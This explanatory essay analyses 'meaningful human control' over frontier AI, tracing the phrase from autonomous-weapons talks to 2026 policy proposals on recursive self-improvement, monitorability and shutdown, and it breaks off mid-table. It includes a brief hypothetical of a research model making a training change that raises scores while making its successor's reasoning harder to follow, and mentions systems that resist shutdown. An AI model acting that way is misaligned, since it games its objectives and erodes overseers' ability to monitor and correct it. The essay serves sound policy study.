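# Meaningful human control over advanced AI: what it requires, who defines it and who can enforce it

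## What is being controlled when people speak of human control over advanced AI?

Human control over advanced AI is the demand that people keep the power to direct, change or stop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Governments, campaign groups and the companies that build the systems all say they support it. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it a "core principle" behind which nations must rally. These systems are general-purpose models, programs that write text and software and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data rather than by writing them by hand. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,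 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind.

The demand for human control over advanced AI covers both the behaviour of a running system and the conduct of the company that builds it. Controlling the system means that a person can see what the model is doing, correct it and switch it off. Controlling the company means controlling its decisions about whether to train a stronger model, what to use it for and whom to give it to. One kind of control can exist without the other. An engineer may be able to switch off a model that the company should never have trained, and a careful board may approve the release of a system that nobody can reliably steer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it and how well they can look inside it, and also on whether its developers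 are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026). Much of the political dispute is about whether developers should be required to do so. What follows is mainly about the company's decisions, and discusses the behaviour of running systems where a decision depends on it.

### Seven decisions in the life of a model

A frontier model passes through at least seven decision points between planning and retirement, and the person deciding normally works for the developer. Some companies have review bodies that advise on the larger decisions, but management makes the final choice. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, made a similar observation in a letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026. According to a summary by the business news site Inc. Russia, they wrote that developers decide for themselves how much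 danger is acceptable in their products, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits.

Pretraining is the first stage in building a model, in which it learns to predict text and other data on a very large number of chips. Senior management decides when to start, because it has to commit the chips and the money. It can also stop the run and delete the weights, though it loses what it has already spent. The Japanese trade outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), reports that Anthropic decided in the autumn of 2026 to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to let the company protect its weights better and improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic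 says it will wait longer if the work is not good enough by January. The commentator behind Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the November date or will see the run begin. He does believe there was a delay, since Anthropic had also disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The company makes a series of smaller decisions here, such as whether to add tasks, extend a run or start a new one on a model it had thought finished. Research managers can make many of these decisions without consulting the chief executive. Developers save copies of the weights during training so they can return to an earlier copy if the model develops unwanted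 behaviour. This works as long as somebody notices the behaviour and the model has done nothing outside its training environment.

Internal deployment begins when a company lets its staff use a model for the company's own work. Management or the head of research makes the decision, and customers need not be told. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the AISI directors warn that companies increasingly run their strongest models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and that some of these models may never be released. A company can cut off access quickly, but the code the model wrote and any settings it changed stay in the company's systems until someone finds them. Internal deployment can also happen in stages. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the "full" internal deployment of one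 frontier model, which suggests that a partial deployment came first.

A company that already uses a model for office work and bug fixes makes a further decision when it uses the model for research on its successor. Anthropic has begun to treat this as a separate step. Mynavi News describes a trial rule that bars the company, for 14 days after training ends, from using a frontier-advancing model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Security and safety research may continue during that time with models the company has judged safe for internal use. A model's contribution to its successor is probably harder to trace than anything else a company might want to undo. The company would have to identify a point before the contribution and retrain the successor from there.

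Release means letting people outside the company use the model, usually through an app or an interface that passes their requests to the developer's machines. Top management decides whether to release a model. Because the weights stay on those machines, the company can still tighten the safeguards, close an account or shut down the service. But it cannot take back what users have already obtained from the model, such as working attack software. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

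Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer's management also makes this decision, and it is the last one the developer makes about those copies. Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight once others deploy it, and that users can remove its built-in controls by fine-tuning, a short course of further training. They do not condemn the practice, but they ask for an argument that people cannot misuse the model in certain ways, that misuse by others is not the developer's responsibility, or that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. Theft of the weights has the same result without any decision by the company, which is one reason the security of weights belongs in a discussion of control.

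Finally, withdrawal is the decision to take a model out of service. The developer makes this decision and can reverse it as long as it keeps the model's weights. Withdrawal affects only the copies that the developer hosts or can order others to shut down, and the model may still run inside the company after customers lose access.

Public argument about AI tends to focus on controlling release, which comes late in the sequence above. By the time anyone asks whether the public should have a model, it may have spent months on internal work and helped to build its successor. Amodei's proposals for legislation cover these earlier stages too. They would require a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model, when it starts to use one internally, and before general release.

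### Control, oversight and the loop

Policy documents often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood wrote their paper because the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the OECD's AI principles all rely on such terms, whose meaning is often unclear or disputed. They drew their definitions from research on company boards, where a 2017 paper by Cullen and Brennan had found the same confusion. They define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight as watching over other people's activities without carrying them out. For AI, control covers the technical and operational measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or give people an incentive to avoid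 future ones.

They separate oversight from control because oversight alone cannot prevent harm. A red team, testers who attack a model before deployment, may find a dangerous flaw, but this protects nobody unless someone can fix the model or hold it back. A company that advertises human oversight may therefore have plenty of people reading logs but no one able to intervene. They admit that the boundary is not always sharp. An inspector at the end of an automated production line could be described as oversight of the machines or as part of the line's own control. They accept either description, provided that the firm states which it has chosen and how the arrangement is supposed to catch faults.

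Each also has conditions, and advanced AI makes most of them hard to meet. Control requires either limits that people can specify in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. A car's fuel injection meets the first condition, since engineers know the whole system and every state it can enter. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing such limits becomes impossible when the context shifts and the scope of action is open, and they think it is far from clear that anyone can ever do it robustly for frontier models. Oversight of a running system requires a person who understands it and has time to step in before the harm. Their example is software written by a language model. Engineers can test the changes, but watching them live is of little use, because even the people who develop a complex system often do not know what a change to it will do. Oversight after the event requires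 somebody to be able to detect the failure and, if the aim is to put things right, to reverse the harm. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer in time can get the money back, but a developer cannot recall model weights it has published.

Manheim and Homewood write about systems and count every governance measure as oversight, which would include a government order forbidding a training run. Their definition of control is too narrow for decisions by companies. From here on, control means the power to direct, change or stop a system or a decision before or while it takes effect. Oversight means watching, checking and correcting a system or a decision, often afterwards, with or without the power to stop it. This wider definition of control keeps the most important part of theirs, which is whether anyone can act in time.

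Engineers use the image of a loop to describe a person's role in operating an automated system. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person makes or approves a decision. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. All three terms describe control over a running system, and they don't cover who decides what the system is used for. A company might require an employee to approve every command a model issues, yet decide by itself, in one afternoon, to use that model to help develop its successor.

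### A model at work on its successor

Suppose a company has trained a model more capable than any before it. No customer has used it, and the company has no immediate plan to release it. Its researchers want to use it to help develop the next model by writing training code, running experiments and suggesting changes to the data. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this use. Someone has to decide, on some evidence, whether to allow it, and it is an open question whether anyone else could block it once it is approved.

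Leading companies have begun to use each generation of AI systems to help build the next, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which grew out of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Experts at the workshop disagreed about how far this process could go. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If the process ran without human intervention, it would be full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn.

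Anthropic's 14-day rule is one company's answer to the case, and it is much shorter than the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Tech Trenches also criticizes the rule's exemption for safety research, because Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written in November 2026 by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), explains why a government should care about a decision made so deep inside a company. In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors say they believe, but "remain highly uncertain", that if nothing changes, the abilities of AI systems may outrun people's means of overseeing and controlling them. They add that today's safety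 techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also think AI self-improvement without human involvement has come a lot closer in recent months.

Inc. Russia, citing the letter, reports that in August 2026 Claude models did the main part of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors acknowledge that much of this evidence rests on the developers' own internal estimates. AISI's research on cyber tasks is a better check because the institute does not sell the models. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that the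 length of the tasks AI could complete autonomously had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. However, this trend is in hacking skill and provides little direct evidence about research.

The letter's strongest argument does not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and whatever those systems miss can pass into the next generation of models. The directors think automation could speed up AI progress substantially as early as 2027, but they do not claim to know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or fresh training data could slow progress, as could the models' poor grasp of ambiguous results. Anthropic has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

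## Where does the phrase "meaningful human control" come from, and what did it require?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, and remote pilots make all the targeting decisions for some military drones.

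Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons policy. By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sometimes get credit for the phrase because of their 2018 paper. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit them at first, but their fuller history of the term begins with Article 36.

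Article 36 argued that most people would reject a machine that used force with no human control at all. It said they should also reject an arrangement in which a person presses the fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without knowing what is happening where the weapon is used. The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude this second case. It wanted meaningful control over each individual attack, so a careful decision to send the weapon into the field would not be enough.

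In a 2016 briefing, Article 36 set out four elements of meaningful human control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user must have accurate information about the weapon, the intended outcome and the surroundings. Someone must exercise judgment and act in time, with a chance to intervene later. There must also be a working system of accountability. Because the first element concerns design, a weapon could fail the test before any soldier used it.

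Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American security scholars, proposed a less demanding account in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security. They took as their benchmark the control that soldiers already have over ordinary weapons, many of which nobody can call back after firing. Their account has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
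- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

None of these components requires that a person be able to intervene after launch, so a homing missile could meet Horowitz and Scharre's test but might not meet Article 36's.

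### The American rule of "appropriate" judgment

The United States already had its own rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Judgment here is also broader than control, because it covers the decision about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each strike.

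The difference matters for a drone that searches a large area for several hours and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile. The department could field it under the directive if the weapon had passed its tests and reviews and a commander had judged the mission careful and lawful. It would fail Article 36's test because nobody would know the circumstances of each attack. If an operator instead approved every target on a screen within seconds, without knowing how the computer chose it, the directive would class the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person selects the targets. The department would then decide whether the operator's judgment was appropriate. The weapon would still fail Article 36's test, because the operator would only be pressing a fire button when the computer indicated a target.

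The directive is stricter than Article 36's phrase in one respect, because it names who must review a weapon. Some weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon must also be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A weapon with a well-informed operator and a reliable abort switch would still breach the directive if it had not gone through a required review. However, the American reviewers belong to the same department that is seeking the weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive their review for urgent military need. Congress has a right to be told about such waivers, but that right gives it no power to stop them.

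### What the UN talks agreed

Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. All 128 states in the convention could take part, and the group worked by consensus. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American terms "judgement" and "appropriate" with the campaigners' term "control".

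The measures listed under the formula were more informative than the formula itself. States were to keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. The people responsible for its use had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, even through machine learning during the mission. The draft also asked for a defined perimeter, a restriction to military objects, and either timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism. None of these measures required a person to approve each strike. The experts mostly treated human control as limits that people set in advance.

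In March 2026 the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations rejected as too weak. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China favours banning systems without meaningful human involvement and regulating the rest, but supports negotiating a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature".

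The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 to 5 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross had described the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), the American and Russian delegations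 also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

A smaller dispute concerned word order. In a statement dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a machine-made United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate refers to "control and human judgment", which does not require the control to be human. The delegate also stated for the record that the Turkish government understands these words to set no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control of a weapon. A week later, Russia's delegate said human control was important for obeying the law but that each state should decide the form and methods of that control, according to the United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

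The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. A month earlier, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations. But any single country can block an agreement under this convention, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. No protocol to the convention yet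 specifically requires human control.

### Is the vagueness a fault?

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof defended leaving the phrase somewhat vague. An imprecise standard can win the support of states that would never agree on details, and it can adapt as the technology changes. But she argued that the phrase needs a minimum meaning, so that no state can read it in a way that weakens the protections of existing humanitarian law. For example, a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers does not become acceptable just because a human operates it.

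The events of 2026 partly support her first point. Governments with opposed policies accepted the September report, and at least two of them said they thought it required little. Their acceptance kept the talks going but did not settle whether a state may use any particular weapon. Her minimum also offers campaigners less than they want, since Russia and the United States already accept that humanitarian law applies and argue that it is sufficient.

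The Red Cross proposes a better approach, because governments can follow it without deciding what "meaningful" means. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These two rules would not cover every question of control, but an inspector could at least check a weapon's target profile against them.

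Philosophers have also questioned what the phrase means and what it is for. In *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2024), Scott Robbins analyzes the phrase word by word, and Liu and Xu cite him for the lack of any universally accepted definition. Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people who call for meaningful human control often fail to say what it is for. She identified five common purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent, and the stability of institutions. These purposes can conflict. If a machine aims better than a soldier, giving the soldier control reduces precision, but someone who cares about dignity may still want a human to decide.

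A vague legal term can still work if courts define it by deciding cases, as they have over many years with "reasonable care", which is no more precise than "meaningful human control". But the weapons talks have not created a court or an inspector, so each government interprets the phrase for itself. Davidovic's complaint would be harder to resolve, because even a court would need to know which purpose human control was meant to serve.

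### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are at least clear about their purpose. They want to preserve human moral responsibility for what an autonomous system does. As Liu and Xu explain, they adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called guidance control. On this theory people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons for and against acting, and if that mechanism is their own. Normally the mechanism is a person's own capacity to deliberate. The two philosophers extended the idea to machines and the organisations around them, and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

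- **Tracking.** The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices, programs or layers of organisation lie between the people and the effect.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

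Suppose a drone circles over an area for two hours and dives at any radar emitting a particular signal. Its commander wants to destroy the enemy's air defences, but she also has strong reasons not to hit a hospital. In an empty desert the drone tracks her reasons well enough, because attacking any radar that emits the signal serves her aim and endangers no hospital. If the enemy parks the radar beside a hospital, she has strong reasons not to attack it, but the drone will dive anyway. Tracking then fails, even though the drone is working as its engineers intended. A smaller search area would help, as would a radio link that let her call off the attack.

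Tracing can fail in the same attack for a different reason. The engineer knows that the drone reacts only to the signal but does not know where the army will use it. The commander knows about the hospital but wrongly believes the drone can recognise it. Tracing requires at least one person to understand both the drone and the circumstances of its use, and neither of them does. Better training for commanders would fix this problem but would not improve tracking.

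Neither condition requires a person to approve the strike. In the right surroundings, a weapon could meet both with no human in the loop, and it could fail both if its operator approves whatever appears on the screen. The account is therefore more useful than a simple demand for a human in the loop, but it is also harder for an inspector to apply, because "relevant reasons" can't be verified with a checklist.

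### Applying the conditions to a model that helps build its successor

For the model working on its successor, tracking applies first to the model's own behaviour. Its researchers want a successor that does well on tests and whose reasoning they can inspect. Suppose the model finds a change to the training code that raises the scores but makes the successor's written reasoning harder to follow. If it makes the change, it is responding to the scores but not to the researchers' other reasons, much as the drone responded to the signal but not to the hospital. This part of the theory carries over well, but tracking is harder to prove for a research model, which meets new problems every day, than for a radar seeker, which engineers can test against a fairly short list of signals.

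Tracking can also apply to the company, since the theory allows for layers of organisation between a person and an effect. The test is whether the company would have decided differently if the evidence had been worse. Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research passes only if a finding during that time could make the company cancel its plans. Its decision to postpone pretraining until January is some evidence that security concerns can change its plans.

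It is hard to say whose reasons count. Humanitarian law answers much of this for the drone. A commander who wants a quick victory still may not ignore the civilians nearby. A company deciding whether to train a stronger model has no list of duties as old or as widely accepted, and its decisions might respond very well to its managers' wish to stay ahead of a competitor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would answer that only relevant moral reasons count. That seems right, but someone still has to say which reasons those are, and most of the people who bear the risk are outside the company.

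Tracing is difficult to apply here because there is no single operator. A researcher starts the job, a research manager has approved the use of the model, senior management has paid for the chips, and the chief executive answers for all of it in public. The chief executive can easily meet the second half of the condition, because he knows people will hold him responsible. The first half is harder to meet because it requires knowing what the system can do. In the drone example, the engineer had the missing knowledge, but with a successor model it may not exist anywhere, since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before the company has trained it.

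Perhaps, then, no one can have meaningful human control over this work in the strict sense. A weaker version of tracing seems more practical. It would require a named person who understands what the tests have and have not established, and who knows they will be blamed if they go ahead. That person would also need the power to refuse, which tracing does not guarantee, since someone can understand a system and take the blame for it without having had the power to stop it.

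The lack of a single target is also a problem. A strike happens at one place and time, whereas a research model's influence spreads through later training runs, and how much harm it does may depend on a release decision someone else makes months later. Some measures in the December 2025 weapons draft therefore carry over better than others. Limits on the area and duration of an attack could become limits on computing power, running time and access to the company's systems. The rule that a weapon must not rewrite its own mission has a close counterpart in a rule that a model must not change its successor's training goals without human approval. Deactivation carries over worst, because the company can stop the research model in a moment but the model's code and choice of data remain in the successor.

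### Who sets the condition: the Anthropic dispute

Early in 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about who may set a condition of human control. The government pressed Anthropic to revise its terms of use for Claude, which prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. OpenAI reportedly reached an agreement with the defence department, now called the Department of War, under which its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons in cases that required human control. The US military meanwhile continued to use Claude during its war on Iran.

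The two conditions differ in who decides when human control is required, though they sound alike. Anthropic had written its own prohibition and expected the customer to follow it. The reported OpenAI clause takes effect only where another rule already requires human control. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of appropriate judgment and leaves the department to interpret it. If that is the relevant rule, the department would largely decide when the clause applied.

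The department has a good argument for its position. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier that wants a say in how the army fights. A commander also cannot plan an operation around terms that a company might change. But Anthropic knows more than its customer about where its model is unreliable, and a supplier is normally free to refuse work it considers unsafe. Even so, a contract is a weak way to control a weapon, because the company would first have to learn of a breach, probably from the military itself, and by then the attack would be over.

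## What do the current formulations for advanced AI require?

Between March and November 2026, governments, campaigners and the heads of two AI companies each tried to define human control over advanced AI. None of their statements is legally binding. Four ideas recur in them: people should be able to stop a system, people should take part in each step of building it, its capability should stay below a ceiling, and the public should agree to it first. Most of the statements combine two or more of these ideas, which is partly why they sound alike.

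In the weapons talks, agreeing on a phrase settled little, because each government still interpreted it for itself. It therefore helps to ask the same five questions about every statement on advanced AI: what is controlled, which humans control it, what test would show that they do, who judges the test, and what happens if the test is not met.

### The power to step in

On 30 November 10 Downing Street published four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants urgent international agreement:

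- AI does "what we want", and we can notice when something goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Only the guardrail about intervening describes control. It requires more than an off-switch, because someone has to notice the fault before they can intervene. Its weak point is that "we" could mean the user, the developer or the public. For example, a company that uses its newest model to develop a successor may be getting exactly what it wants, while people outside the company want something else.

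The guardrails on reporting and expert checks are forms of oversight, but Burnham's wording does not give experts the power to overrule the developers whose work they check. Public confidence also differs from public consent, since a good advertising campaign could produce confidence without consent.

The British text is a starting point for negotiation, which may close some of these gaps. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham hopes the group will sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

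The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition of public figures and technical experts announced in March, states the same idea more plainly. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Richard Branson and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. According to The News International's summary, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration says that people must have the authority to shut down powerful systems immediately, and that companies must not build reckless systems that replicate themselves or resist being switched off. The second requirement supports the first, because an off-switch is of little use if the system can interfere with it.

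The coalition also wants criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. No other statement compared here includes penalties for individuals. These penalties would apply after the harm, so they might make executives more careful, but they would not give anyone the power to stop a particular training run.

In September AI Safety Connect, a group that brings together scientists, lawmakers and civil society organisations, held a conference alongside the UN General Assembly. Participants called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to El Cronista's *UN*. They cited several security breaches from the summer, some of which independent researchers had found before the companies did. That is a good reason to ask for inspections as well as shutdown mechanisms, because a company can't shut down a system in response to a breach it hasn't discovered.

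### What 22 leaders signed

A larger group of governments asked for something looser. Twenty-two political leaders, including the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister, the South African president and the president of the European Commission, declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They do not define direction, oversight or control, so the practical content comes from the demands that follow.

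They ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

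The word "mandatory" appears in a demand addressed to companies, about protocols that they would write themselves, so a developer could arguably comply just by making testing compulsory under its own policy. The proposed institution could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the leaders do not suggest that it could forbid anything.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, specifies no thresholds, and launched without the signatures of the United States, China, Britain and France. For the companies discussed here, the American absence matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States.

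Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the leaders a week later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). The institute is a campaign group whose projects include the Pro-Human Declaration. Brakel called the proposed institution an excellent first step but asked for independent, binding oversight. He also wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe.

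### People in every step

Being able to stop a process is different from taking part in it. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, told the AI Safety Connect conference that once people leave the loop, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that a system is pursuing the objective they want. Burnham seems to share this concern. He told members of Parliament that Britain would try to ensure human control "at every level" of AI development, which might mean every stage of the work or every layer of the organisation. A developer could satisfy one without the other.

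Amodei proposes a less strict limit. One of his five principles for legislation is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would stop a model from building its successor with no human involvement but still allow a great deal of automated research. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not do so.

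A limit on "full" recursive self-improvement depends on how "full" is defined. The Associated Press, in reporting carried by Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*, found that leading companies disagree on what recursive self-improvement is. Some use the term whenever an AI system contributes to improving a model, and others only when AI does the work autonomously. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the agency that, under the broad definition, it has been happening for years, because researchers already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Under the narrow definition, a company could comply with the limit by having one employee approve the model's plans once a week.

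Bengio's own proposal to ban fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, reported in BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*, has the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to write guidance for developers, describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

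Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes Amodei's waiting period, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The wait would apply even if people supervised every experiment, so nobody would first have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Someone would still have to decide what "much more capable" means.

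### A ceiling on capability

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. They argue that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. People might be able to switch such a system off without knowing when they should.

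The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on monitorability, which is roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing. They say models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

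They propose to locate the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words it equals exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If a model gives the right word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in the next, the geometric mean is one quarter, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

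Perplexity is a single number that is hard to dispute, which is an advantage when measuring progress in training, but it has several problems as a legal or industrial limit. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much better at research without changing its perplexity. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

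A more basic gap is that Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people but do not explain how to turn a perplexity score into a distance from human intelligence. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He expects monitorability and alignment to constrain progress in the near term, and these are probably the more useful part of the proposal. If a rule barred developers from proceeding when people can no longer follow what a model is doing, an assessor would at least have something to investigate.

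The essay does not name an assessor. It acknowledges that interpreting shared standards will require "some degree of judgment" but does not say whose. The omission is a little surprising because, according to Business Standard, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had proposed international oversight in 2023, with independent inspections and possible restrictions on deployment.

### The public's agreement

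Altman and Brockman write that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". OpenAI had taken a similar position in September, saying that whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

The Pro-Human coalition also wants the public to decide, but it wants the race towards superintelligence halted until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support. OpenAI considers it imperative to continue building smarter AI while society decides. If the public never reaches a clear view, work stays halted under the coalition's rule and continues under OpenAI's, at least up to whatever limit the companies have agreed.

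Neither side explains how anyone would know that society had answered. A poll cited with the declaration found that Americans preferred human control to faster development by eight to one. But respondents were choosing between two general aims, and most people would choose control over speed if they didn't have to give anything up for it. A poll about one company's plan to train one model might come out differently. Burnham's version is more concrete, since he wants elected governments to shape the future of AI. A government can at least make an identifiable decision, though the people affected by a frontier model live in many countries and only some of them could vote for that government.

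### The answers side by side

In the table, "blank" means that a text gives no answer, and "not reported" means that press accounts of the statement give none.

| Formulation | What is controlled | Which humans control it | Test of control | Who judges | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails, 10 Downing Street | AI systems and developers' handling of risk | "We", undefined | People can notice a fault and step in; no measure yet | Independent experts can check; standards still to come | Blank |
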